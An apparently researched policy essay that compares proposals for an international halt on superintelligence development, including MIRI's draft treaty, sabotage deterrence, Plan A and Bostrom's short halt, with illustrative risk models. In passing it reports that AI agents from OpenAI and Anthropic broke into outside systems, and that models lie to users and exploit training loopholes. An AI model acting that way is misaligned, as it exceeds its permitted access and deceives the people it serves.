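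If a state went ahead anyway, the parties would start with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage its AI work with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its AI hardware by military force. The draft calls these steps "Protective Actions". They must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker has to explain publicly what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Any party can act on its own, and the coalition's council reviews the action afterwards.

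In principle, a state could trigger Protective Actions quite easily, because the draft counts any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-party with 10,000 H100e could pass 10^24 operations in about three days, and the resulting model would have used less compute than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. Bombing a data centre over such a model would hardly be proportionate, but the parties would have to decide when force became proportionate. The parties promise not to treat each other's Protective Actions as provocations, but a non-party has made no such promise and might well retaliate.

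The two leading powers, the United States and China, would be much harder to discipline. They are the only initial members of the council, which acts by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 states that could approve surprise inspections by majority vote. The later version is probably more acceptable to both countries, but if one of them hides a programme, the other's main remedy is to act alone.

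The draft agreement would let a party leave with 12 months' notice, provided it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and put up with the sanctions. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as mutual kill switches in American and Chinese data centres, or chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. A kill switch would make it much harder to leave and race, but it would also let each country shut down much of the other's computing during an unrelated dispute.

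### The cost of strict enforcement

Denial also has drawbacks inside the coalition. To enforce the research ban, governments might begin by monitoring the few hundred people thought critical to frontier AI. But Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The further governments extended this monitoring, the more it would resemble general surveillance.

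The draft suggests that parties consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. MIRI wants people to risk arrest if they move abroad to continue banned research. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a hold-out to hire.

If the research ban failed, monitoring would have to cover more hardware. If methods improved threefold every year, the limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to about 0.6 after three years to restrict the same capability, and monitoring would soon have to include gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They accept restrictions on a fairly small group of researchers partly to avoid restricting everyone who owns a computer.

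They concede that an authoritarian government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that a race is worse because the people who controlled a successful superintelligence, perhaps one to ten of them, could gain unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

That is a good answer if the alternative is a race that ends with a few people in control. But it leaves open how the controls would end. The agreement has no expiry date, and either the United States or China could veto a relaxation. Scher and colleagues see the veto as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. It could also keep a halt in place after most governments thought it safe to resume development, which is the permanent ban on one side of Bostrom's dilemma.

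### Making it pay to join

Chips are also the main reward for joining. Under MIRI's plan, parties could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for permitted work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and help pay their costs. Monitoring outsiders is expensive, especially at the start when there are many of them, so MIRI expects the United States and China to do much of this work before smaller countries join. Parties would also ban imports of AI services from non-parties, so that companies outside the agreement couldn't undercut those bound by its rules.

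The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. Its parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A factory that moved to a non-party state would lose its customers in the party states, which discouraged such moves. As more countries joined, non-parties had fewer countries to trade these goods with, so staying out became less attractive.

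Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that helped with their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. It helped that manufacturers could switch to substitutes, which they could often sell at a profit, but superintelligence has no obvious substitute. The trade rules also did not stop Chinese foam makers from using CFC-11 illegally long after China had joined.

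The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar approach to carbon emissions in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The threat is fairly credible because a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, if foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. In his model of 15 regions, no club that made large cuts in emissions survived without a penalty on outsiders. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to get nearly every region to join. At $100 a tonne, many regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

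An AI halt would be more like the $100 club. American goods exports are worth roughly 7 per cent of GDP, so if every other country charged a 10 per cent tariff and American exporters bore all of it, the cost would be about 0.7 per cent of GDP. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about three times that much in 2026. A tariff might persuade a country with a small AI industry to join, but it probably wouldn't persuade the United States.

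Rewards and penalties can work together, as the earlier example of states A, B and C shows. Stopping left C 35 points worse off overall, so it preferred a 25-point penalty to joining. If members also receive chips and other benefits worth 15 points, C does better by joining. But it would do even better by taking the benefits and continuing to build in secret, if it isn't caught.

Suppose a cheat that gets caught loses the benefits and also incurs the 25-point penalty. B, which loses 20 points by stopping, will then comply if the chance of getting caught is above 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without the benefits. C will comply only if the chance is above 87.5 per cent. The benefits make B more likely to comply, but they also bring in C, which is likely to cheat.

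C would also have supervised chips on its own territory, and could keep them if it expelled the inspectors, much as India used its Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for a nuclear test. Scher and colleagues worry more about chip-making equipment, because chips usually last only a few years but a factory can keep producing them. A party would therefore need American and Chinese approval to buy such equipment. The council could also cap chip production, so that no party built up a large stock of chips before leaving the agreement.

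### Threatening to attack

A government can threaten a rival's AI projects without any treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

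The threat can deter both non-parties and defectors because it doesn't depend on who has signed the agreement. The Protective Actions in the MIRI draft would give the threat a legal basis. The draft would also make it more credible by concentrating chips in a few declared places, where they are easier to monitor and disable.

MAIM needs much better intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. A government can deter a nuclear attack by promising to retaliate afterwards, without knowing what its enemy is planning. MAIM only works if the attack comes before the project succeeds, so the attacker has to know that the project exists, where its chips are and roughly how close it is to the dangerous capability threshold. The attacker may also have little time. A hidden programme with 500,000 H100e could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days, and destroying the data centre would achieve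 much less once the developer had copied the finished model.

The threat of sabotage therefore works best against large, visible projects, which gives governments a reason to hide theirs, as Iraq did after the bombing of Osirak. Sabotage doesn't always have this effect. Syria, for example, is not known to have replaced the reactor it lost at Al-Kibar. But the threat could add to the shift it is meant to prevent if cautious governments gave up their open projects and reckless ones hid theirs.

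Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI examined a scenario of mutual sabotage in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and thought its risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. They thought the same of every other scenario they examined except one, in which the means to restrict dangerous AI were built and an international halt followed.

A government might also attack a project that doesn't exist. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, claiming that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors had returned several months earlier and found no stockpiles, and nobody found any after the invasion. Iraq had destroyed its old weapons but couldn't convince the United States that it had. A government accused of hiding chips could have the same difficulty.

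In the earlier example of an intelligence agency, three suspicious signs raised the probability of a covert programme from 5 to 59 per cent. If governments attacked whenever the evidence was that strong, they would be wrong about two times in five. Governments that feared AI more would attack on weaker evidence. Suppose a government expects 10 points of harm from an attack, whether or not the programme exists, and 100 from a finished superintelligence. If an attack is sure to work, the government should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a programme is above 10 per cent. At that threshold, nine in ten attacks would hit a country with no covert programme.

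Bostrom lists conflict over accusations of cheating among the ways a pause could backfire. The conflict might also begin with an unexplained cyberattack. OpenAI needed several days to work out that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese government laboratory during a crisis, Beijing might not have waited for an explanation. A treaty can make such mistakes less likely by giving governments a way to ask questions before they attack. The MIRI draft gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and requires it to let approved challenge inspectors in within 24 hours. A country outside the treaty would not have to answer.

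### More legal chips, or none

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* tries to make a hidden programme matter less. Both *Plan A* and the MIRI draft let parties keep making chips. The MIRI draft caps the size of training runs, but *Plan A* lets them grow, and its regulators mainly try to slow improvements in methods so that most progress comes from extra compute.

The reason, a co-author explained in a discussion of Larsen's list of further work on *Plan A*, is that better methods spread to covert programmes but compute doesn't. In the scenario, legal developers use about 100 million H100e for research, 200 times the hidden programme's 500,000. If methods stood still and the legal stock doubled every year, the ratio would reach 1,600 after three years. If the legal stock stayed the same and published methods doubled what each chip could do every year, the hidden programme would improve just as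 fast and the ratio would stay at 200.

A growing legal stock of chips protects against a rival that wants to overtake everyone else. It helps less if any superintelligence built too early would kill everyone, because a hidden programme could then be fatal even if it were far behind. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. Even then, the *Plan A* approach has some merit, since slower progress in methods would also slow the hidden programme, and legal developers might use their better AI to find it or defend against it. But they would have to develop that AI without losing control of their own systems.

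Some readers of the scenario would rather dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that could replace them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, which would give other countries plenty of time to intervene. They decided against dismantling because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

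One *Plan A* author thinks dismantling might be as good as the scenario's plan, or better, but worries about chips that governments fail to find. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would give its owner little advantage in *Plan A*, but it might be the largest anywhere in a world with almost no other AI chips. An owner who kept improving its methods through the 2030s while negotiations dragged on could be close to automating AI research by 2040.

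A hidden programme with 100,000 H100e would start about 290-fold short of the hypothetical threshold of 10^29 operations used earlier. It would reach the threshold in about five years if its methods improved threefold a year, or 14 years if they improved 1.5-fold a year. If a fifth of its chips also failed every year, the slower rate would take 31 years. Dismantling is therefore more promising if isolated researchers make slow progress and chips wear out quickly, but nobody has good evidence on either.

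Legal chips bring a different danger. According to Larsen, Tom Davidson has criticised *Plan A* for adding "dry tinder", meaning a growing stock of compute that only regulation keeps out of the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, developers could quickly use that compute for such research, and the race would resume with far more chips than before. Bostrom, like Karnofsky, worries about a similar rush after any pause, and thinks it could be riskier than steady progress would have been.

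The table compares the two dangers, using the same threshold. It assumes, generously, that all the legal chips could work on a single run.

| What happens to legal chips | Legal stock | Size of a hidden 100,000 H100e in comparison | Time to a 10^29 run if the agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep growing in number, as in *Plan A* | 200 million H100e in 2029 | 0.05% | 2 weeks |
| They stay at today's level | 20 million H100e | 0.5% | 5 months |
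| Governments dismantle them | Almost none | Possibly the largest stock anywhere | Perhaps a decade or more of rebuilding first |

A large legal stock is better if the agreement holds and cheating is the main worry, while a small one is better if the agreement is likely to collapse. Larsen suggests studying a version of *Plan A* that limits compute instead of methods. This would answer Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, while a regulator trying to slow improvement in methods has to judge whether a new paper on training data will make models slightly more pleasant to use or much more capable. However, legal progress would then come mostly from methods, which a hidden programme could copy.

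The authors don't claim that their plan is safe or likely. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, they put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### A short halt

Bostrom proposes a short halt to large training runs, with inspections, for a time when American and Chinese projects are equally advanced. The two governments could carry it out without a global coalition, a ban on research or a register of every chip. The halt wouldn't prevent any of the ways to evade an agreement, but because it is short, there would be less time to use them.

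If the halt lasted six months, a third country's developer that started six months behind would only just catch up. A covert programme that inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of finding each year would have an 84 per cent chance of staying hidden until the halt ended, so detection would hardly matter. But with 500,000 H100e, the programme could perform only about 3 × 10^27 operations in that time, or 3 per cent of the 10^29 in the example.

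That reassurance no longer holds if the threshold is close, and Bostrom wants the halt to come late. He thinks extra time is most useful once a system capable of very advanced work exists, because researchers can then test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. If people pause too early, they may decide that the pause was pointless and be less willing to pause again. But a late halt also leaves a cheat with the least work left to reach the threshold. If the threshold were 3 × 10^27 operations, the hidden programme could reach it during the halt.

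The United States and China might also fail to agree on terms. Each side would want to finish its largest training run before the halt began. They would have to decide what counted as a large run, and whether to include the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China might want relief from American chip controls in return. Chinese models are also some months behind, whereas Bostrom assumes the two sides are level. Beijing could reasonably object that a halt would preserve the American lead, and Washington could reasonably object that China would spend the time improving its methods.

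Neither government has shown that it wants a halt, and Scher and colleagues conceded that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough to agree to one. They therefore outlined a series of smaller steps, starting with a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI and first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Later, each country would tell the other in confidence about its most dangerous systems and its data centres, and give notice before its largest training runs. The two countries would test inspections and negotiate limits only after that. The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the understanding on military AI would fit near the beginning of this sequence.

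## Whether a weak agreement is worse than none

Governments that can't agree on strict enforcement have to choose between a weak agreement and none. In the earlier example of five developers, an agreement cut the total risk even though the least cooperative developer ended up doing all the development. But that example covered only one year. Over a longer period, a weak agreement lowers the risk by delaying dangerous AI, but raises it by making a careless developer more likely to build it first.

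### Ten years or forever

Suppose there are two groups of developers, careful ones who mostly obey an agreement and others who don't. Each group has a constant yearly rate of reaching the dangerous capability threshold. Without an agreement, the rate is 0.20 for the careful developers and 0.05 for the others. A weak agreement cuts these rates to 0.01 and 0.04, with the others slowing a little because chips are harder to get. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful developer reaches the threshold first and 30 per cent if one of the others does. These numbers are illustrative.

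If the rates are constant, the chance that somebody reaches the threshold within *T* years is 1 − *e*^(−*λT*), where *λ* is the sum of the two rates. The chance that one of the others reaches it first is their rate divided by *λ*.

| | No agreement | Weak agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first arrival | 4 years | 20 years |
| Chance that one of the others is first | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of any arrival within ten years | 92% | 39% |
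| Chance of catastrophe if somebody arrives | 14% | 26% |
| Catastrophe within ten years | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| Catastrophe over unlimited time | 14% | 26% |

The weak agreement makes a careless winner four times as likely, yet it lowers the risk over the first ten years because there is a good chance that nobody wins in that time. The risk stays lower than with no agreement for about 15 years. Over unlimited time, somebody always reaches the threshold, so the delay no longer helps, and the worse mix of developers makes the weak agreement riskier than none.

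The bottom row assumes that the agreement stays weak forever and that nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. If the delay let researchers halve both chances of catastrophe, the long-run risk under the agreement would be 13 per cent, about the same as the 14 per cent without one.

### Which numbers matter most

Within ten years, the agreement is worse than none only if the other developers are more than five times as dangerous as the careful ones, instead of three times. The evidence on developers' caution can't show whether the difference is that large, because nobody knows how to convert a safety grade into a probability of catastrophe.

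The result is much more sensitive to leakage than to imperfect compliance. If chips and researchers leaving the parties raised the rate of developers outside the agreement by a tenth, from 0.05 to 0.055, the agreement would lose its whole advantage over ten years. If the careful developers kept a rate of 0.03 instead of 0.01, the ten-year risk would rise only from 10.2 to 10.8 per cent. A government with limited money for enforcement should therefore spend it on keeping inputs from developers outside the agreement before pursuing small violations by careful companies.

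Constant rates are unrealistic for a hold-out that needs years to develop better methods before it can build anything dangerous. Its chance of success is close to zero at first and then grows. This makes short halts safer and long ones riskier than in the example.

The example also counts only the risk from whoever arrives first, which assumes that a careful winner protects everyone from the developers behind it. If the others instead carry on and add their own 30 per cent chance of catastrophe when they arrive, the long-run risk is 37 per cent with or without the agreement, since both groups get there eventually. Over ten years, the agreement still cuts the risk from 19.4 to 10.7 per cent. Letting careful developers go first is therefore much less attractive unless they could use their lead to stop the others or defend against them.

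### Arguing about different pauses

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early case against weak agreements in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. She distinguished the pause advocates wanted from the one governments were likely to adopt, which she expected to cover one or more Western countries and leave hardware research alone. She predicted that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, the least safety-conscious researchers would work for companies in other countries (often without leaving home), and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Progress in those countries would then set a deadline for lifting the pause.

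Some of this looks plausible, since Chinese companies did train models on rented computers abroad while chip controls were in place. But Belrose assumed that AI in countries outside the pause would keep improving at a "somewhat reduced pace". In the example, slowing those countries slightly is enough for the agreement to lower the ten-year risk. Her argument therefore works only if those countries are extremely careless or the pause does some other harm, and she thought it would do several. She also opposed a strict global pause, because she thought enforcing it would require a government that might become a permanent tyranny.

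A reader of Bostrom's paper called most of the harms it lists "strawmen". The reader argued that underground research and cheating show only that a pause can fail, and that a failed pause doesn't make it safer to speed up. In the reader's view, a real pause would also cover hardware and algorithms, and would end only by global consensus.

Part of this dispute is about the word "pause". If it means that everyone stops, there can't be a selection effect, because no one keeps building. But a government deciding whether to sign has to consider the agreement it is likely to get, which may be weakly enforced. A stronger objection is that a weakly enforced pause has to be compared with the alternative. Bostrom gives no probabilities for his fourteen harms, so his list can't show that such a pause is worse than a race.

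### Does the time make AI safer?

Bostrom assumes in his simplest timing model that safety research reduces the danger by a fixed percentage every year, so a chance of catastrophe that starts at *p* falls to *pe*^(−*rt*) after *t* years. With a constant arrival rate *λ*, the long-run risk is *pλ*/(*λ* + *r*). The table applies this formula to both groups of developers.

| Yearly fall in danger | Long-run risk, no agreement | Long-run risk, weak agreement |
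|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 26% |
| 3% | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| 7% | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 4.8% |

The weak agreement becomes the safer choice once the danger falls by about 7 per cent a year. Nobody has measured the actual rate of decline, and a halt might change it.

Belrose expected a pause to slow safety research badly. She argued that researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models, and that the field had achieved little before it had them. An agreement could slow the decline in danger somewhat and still leave the long-run risk no higher than it would be without one, but it could not if the decline slowed drastically. If the danger would fall by 10 per cent a year without an agreement, it would have to fall by about 8 per cent a year under one for the long-run risks to be equal. If it would fall by 20 per cent a year without one, it would have to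 fall by 12 per cent under one.

Her argument has weakened with time. A halt now would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents suggest that there is still plenty to learn from these models.

Scher and colleagues think safety research lacks time more than anything else. They point out that developers still can't reliably stop models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their training, which should be far easier than controlling a superintelligence. They also doubt that early human-level AI could safely do the research instead, since people would first have to trust it or control it. Their disagreement with Belrose is about facts, and better evidence on what makes safety research succeed could narrow it.

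Bostrom's more detailed model gives some support to both. He expects moderate progress before anyone has a system capable of very advanced work, then a burst lasting weeks or months once researchers can study such a system. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year, returns to its earlier pace for several years and finally becomes very slow. Under a weak agreement, careful developers would mostly be stuck in the first phase. Whoever built the system would get the burst, but people running a covert programme might not wait for it if they feared discovery.

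The others also have to use the research. If they ignored it, the danger from their systems would stay at 30 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance that they would be first, the long-run risk would stay at 24 per cent or more, however much the careful developers learned. Parties to a halt meant to allow time for safety work therefore have to share the results with non-parties, and perhaps with suspected cheats, without also helping them build more capable systems.

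An imperfect agreement might speed up safety research by giving outsiders more access to companies. In Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes having to justify every request for information when investigating risk at AI companies. The investigators couldn't ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trained its models, and for months only a few people could discuss the answers. The total research transparency in *Plan A* would remove these obstacles, but companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. The METR employee thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors could still get "really far", though it would leave more doubt about which systems to trust.

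### When to give up on an agreement

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might fail. They write that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

In the example with no safety progress, leaders who cared only about the long run would end a weak agreement immediately, because waiting wouldn't change the odds. They have a reason to wait only if they expect safety research or enforcement to improve. The table shows how much the danger must have fallen by the end of the halt for the halt to reduce the long-run risk. It assumes that the halt ends on a fixed date, that the race then resumes at its old pace and, pessimistically, that systems built during the halt don't benefit from the research.

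| Length of halt | Risk of catastrophe during the halt | Fall in danger needed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3% | 4% |
| 5 years | 5.8% | 24% |
| 10 years | 10.2% | 56% |

Enforcement could improve instead. Even with no safety progress, the five-year halt would reduce the long-run risk if it had a one in four chance of becoming a strict agreement that stopped everybody for good. (That ignores the costs of a permanent ban.) This is the best argument for accepting a weak agreement as a first step, and the nuclear inspection system did grow that way. But the parties would have to decide in advance what to do if nothing improved. Otherwise a temporary weak agreement could easily become permanent, which is the worst case in the example.

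The rush that Bostrom and Karnofsky feared after a pause could also be larger the longer the pause lasted. Belrose calculated that if computing power per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, AI hardware would be 16 times as cost-effective after ten years. Her calculation applies to a pause that lets chipmakers keep improving their chips.

Leaders might not know when to stop waiting, because a covert programme's progress would be hidden. A researcher at MIRI has discussed a closely supervised "shadow" project, run by international inspectors with about as many chips as they think a cheat could hide. It would show roughly how far the cheat might have got. The researcher is undecided about the idea, since it could lead responsible governments to build the AI they fear in order to keep up with a covert programme that doesn't exist.

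The AI Futures Project is less worried about hidden programmes, provided the deal begins early. One of *Plan A*'s authors thinks the prospects are very good if it starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and better still if it starts well before that. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that a programme using the 1.5 per cent of chips that governments failed to trace would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

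A covert programme might find a shortcut that needs far fewer chips, such as a design modelled on the brain. *Introduction for and reactions to plan a* replies that such breakthroughs have been rare, and that nobody has explained why a covert programme would be more likely to find one than earlier researchers were. This argument is reasonable for any given year but less reassuring over several decades.

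The project's confidence depends on good enforcement. In the example, an agreement that held the others to a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.04 would cut the ten-year risk to 3.6 per cent. The monitoring needed for this might be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If that is roughly right, cost would be a poor reason to settle for a weak agreement.

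Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that even this plan has a deadline, because the researchers think people can't hold off superintelligence forever. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal collapses. US-Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the Iran nuclear deal broke down much sooner. Covert work and ever cheaper hardware are further reasons to finish within a decade or two.

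### If the rival wins safely

Dodge and Hochberg would object that the example counts only catastrophes. They mainly fear that China will win, which they would consider a disaster even if Chinese engineers kept perfect control of their systems.

The example can also account for enmity. If one of the others wins, there is a 70 per cent chance that no catastrophe follows. Suppose a government considers that outcome *e* times as bad as a catastrophe, where *e* is the race model's measure of enmity. The loss is then 0.3 + 0.7*e* if the others win, compared with 0.1 if the careful developers win. A weak agreement does worse within ten years if the first loss is more than five times the second, which happens when *e* is above about 0.29. A government that considers a rival's safe victory at least a third as bad as a catastrophe should therefore reject the agreement, and evidence about safety alone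 would not change its mind.

Some of their argument can be checked, including the claim that China would cheat. They also say that treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they restricted, while a country that cheated kept learning. Under a halt, careful developers could similarly forget how to judge what a covert programme could do.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative of racing while denying China chips differs from having no agreement. If denial cut the others' rate from 0.05 to 0.02 and the careful developers continued at 0.20, the ten-year risk would be 10.5 per cent, about the same as under the weak agreement. The long-run risk would be only 12 per cent.

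But racing could make the careful developers less careful. If it raised their chance of catastrophe from 10 to 15 per cent, the ten-year risk would be 14.5 per cent, higher than under either of the original options. Denial would also become less effective as China learned to make better chips. In the largely AI-written part of their article, Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. That is longer than the average wait for the first arrival in the example, so denial could last long enough to matter.

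### What delay costs people alive today

The discussion so far has counted only deaths caused by AI. Bostrom also counts deaths that occur while people wait for it, because he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and most diseases. He puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at 40 years today and about 1,400 years after a successful launch. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

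That is a break-even point, not a level of risk he recommends, but his assumptions weigh heavily against a weak agreement. In the example, a third of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes before anyone reached the threshold under the agreement, compared with 9 per cent without one. Assuming that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that success would bring the long lives Bostrom describes, average life expectancy would be about 1,100 years without the agreement and 700 with it.

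Even if the delay completely removed the danger from AI, life expectancy under the agreement would reach only about 950 years. The selection effect hardly matters on this view, since an average delay of 16 years is already too long. The result depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, as in Bostrom's more modest case, a delay that made it completely safe would be slightly better than no agreement, with a life expectancy of 53 years instead of 51.

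Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would judge delay differently. Suppose that research reduces the danger from AI by 10 per cent a year, and that other threats, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. They would then do best to wait until the danger from AI fell below about 1 per cent, which would take about 31 years if it started at 26 per cent. On Bostrom's assumptions about existing people, 19 per cent would be low enough, and reaching it from the same starting point would take about three years.

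Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations. People alive today also have differing interests. Those who are old or seriously ill would generally gain from an earlier launch, while healthy young people would lose less by waiting.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. In the example, the long-run risk is higher than that under both the race and a permanent weak agreement, so they would reject both and try to strengthen enforcement. Bostrom's figures would make the race the better choice. Bostrom and Scher and colleagues could therefore agree on every rate and probability in the example and still give governments opposite advice.
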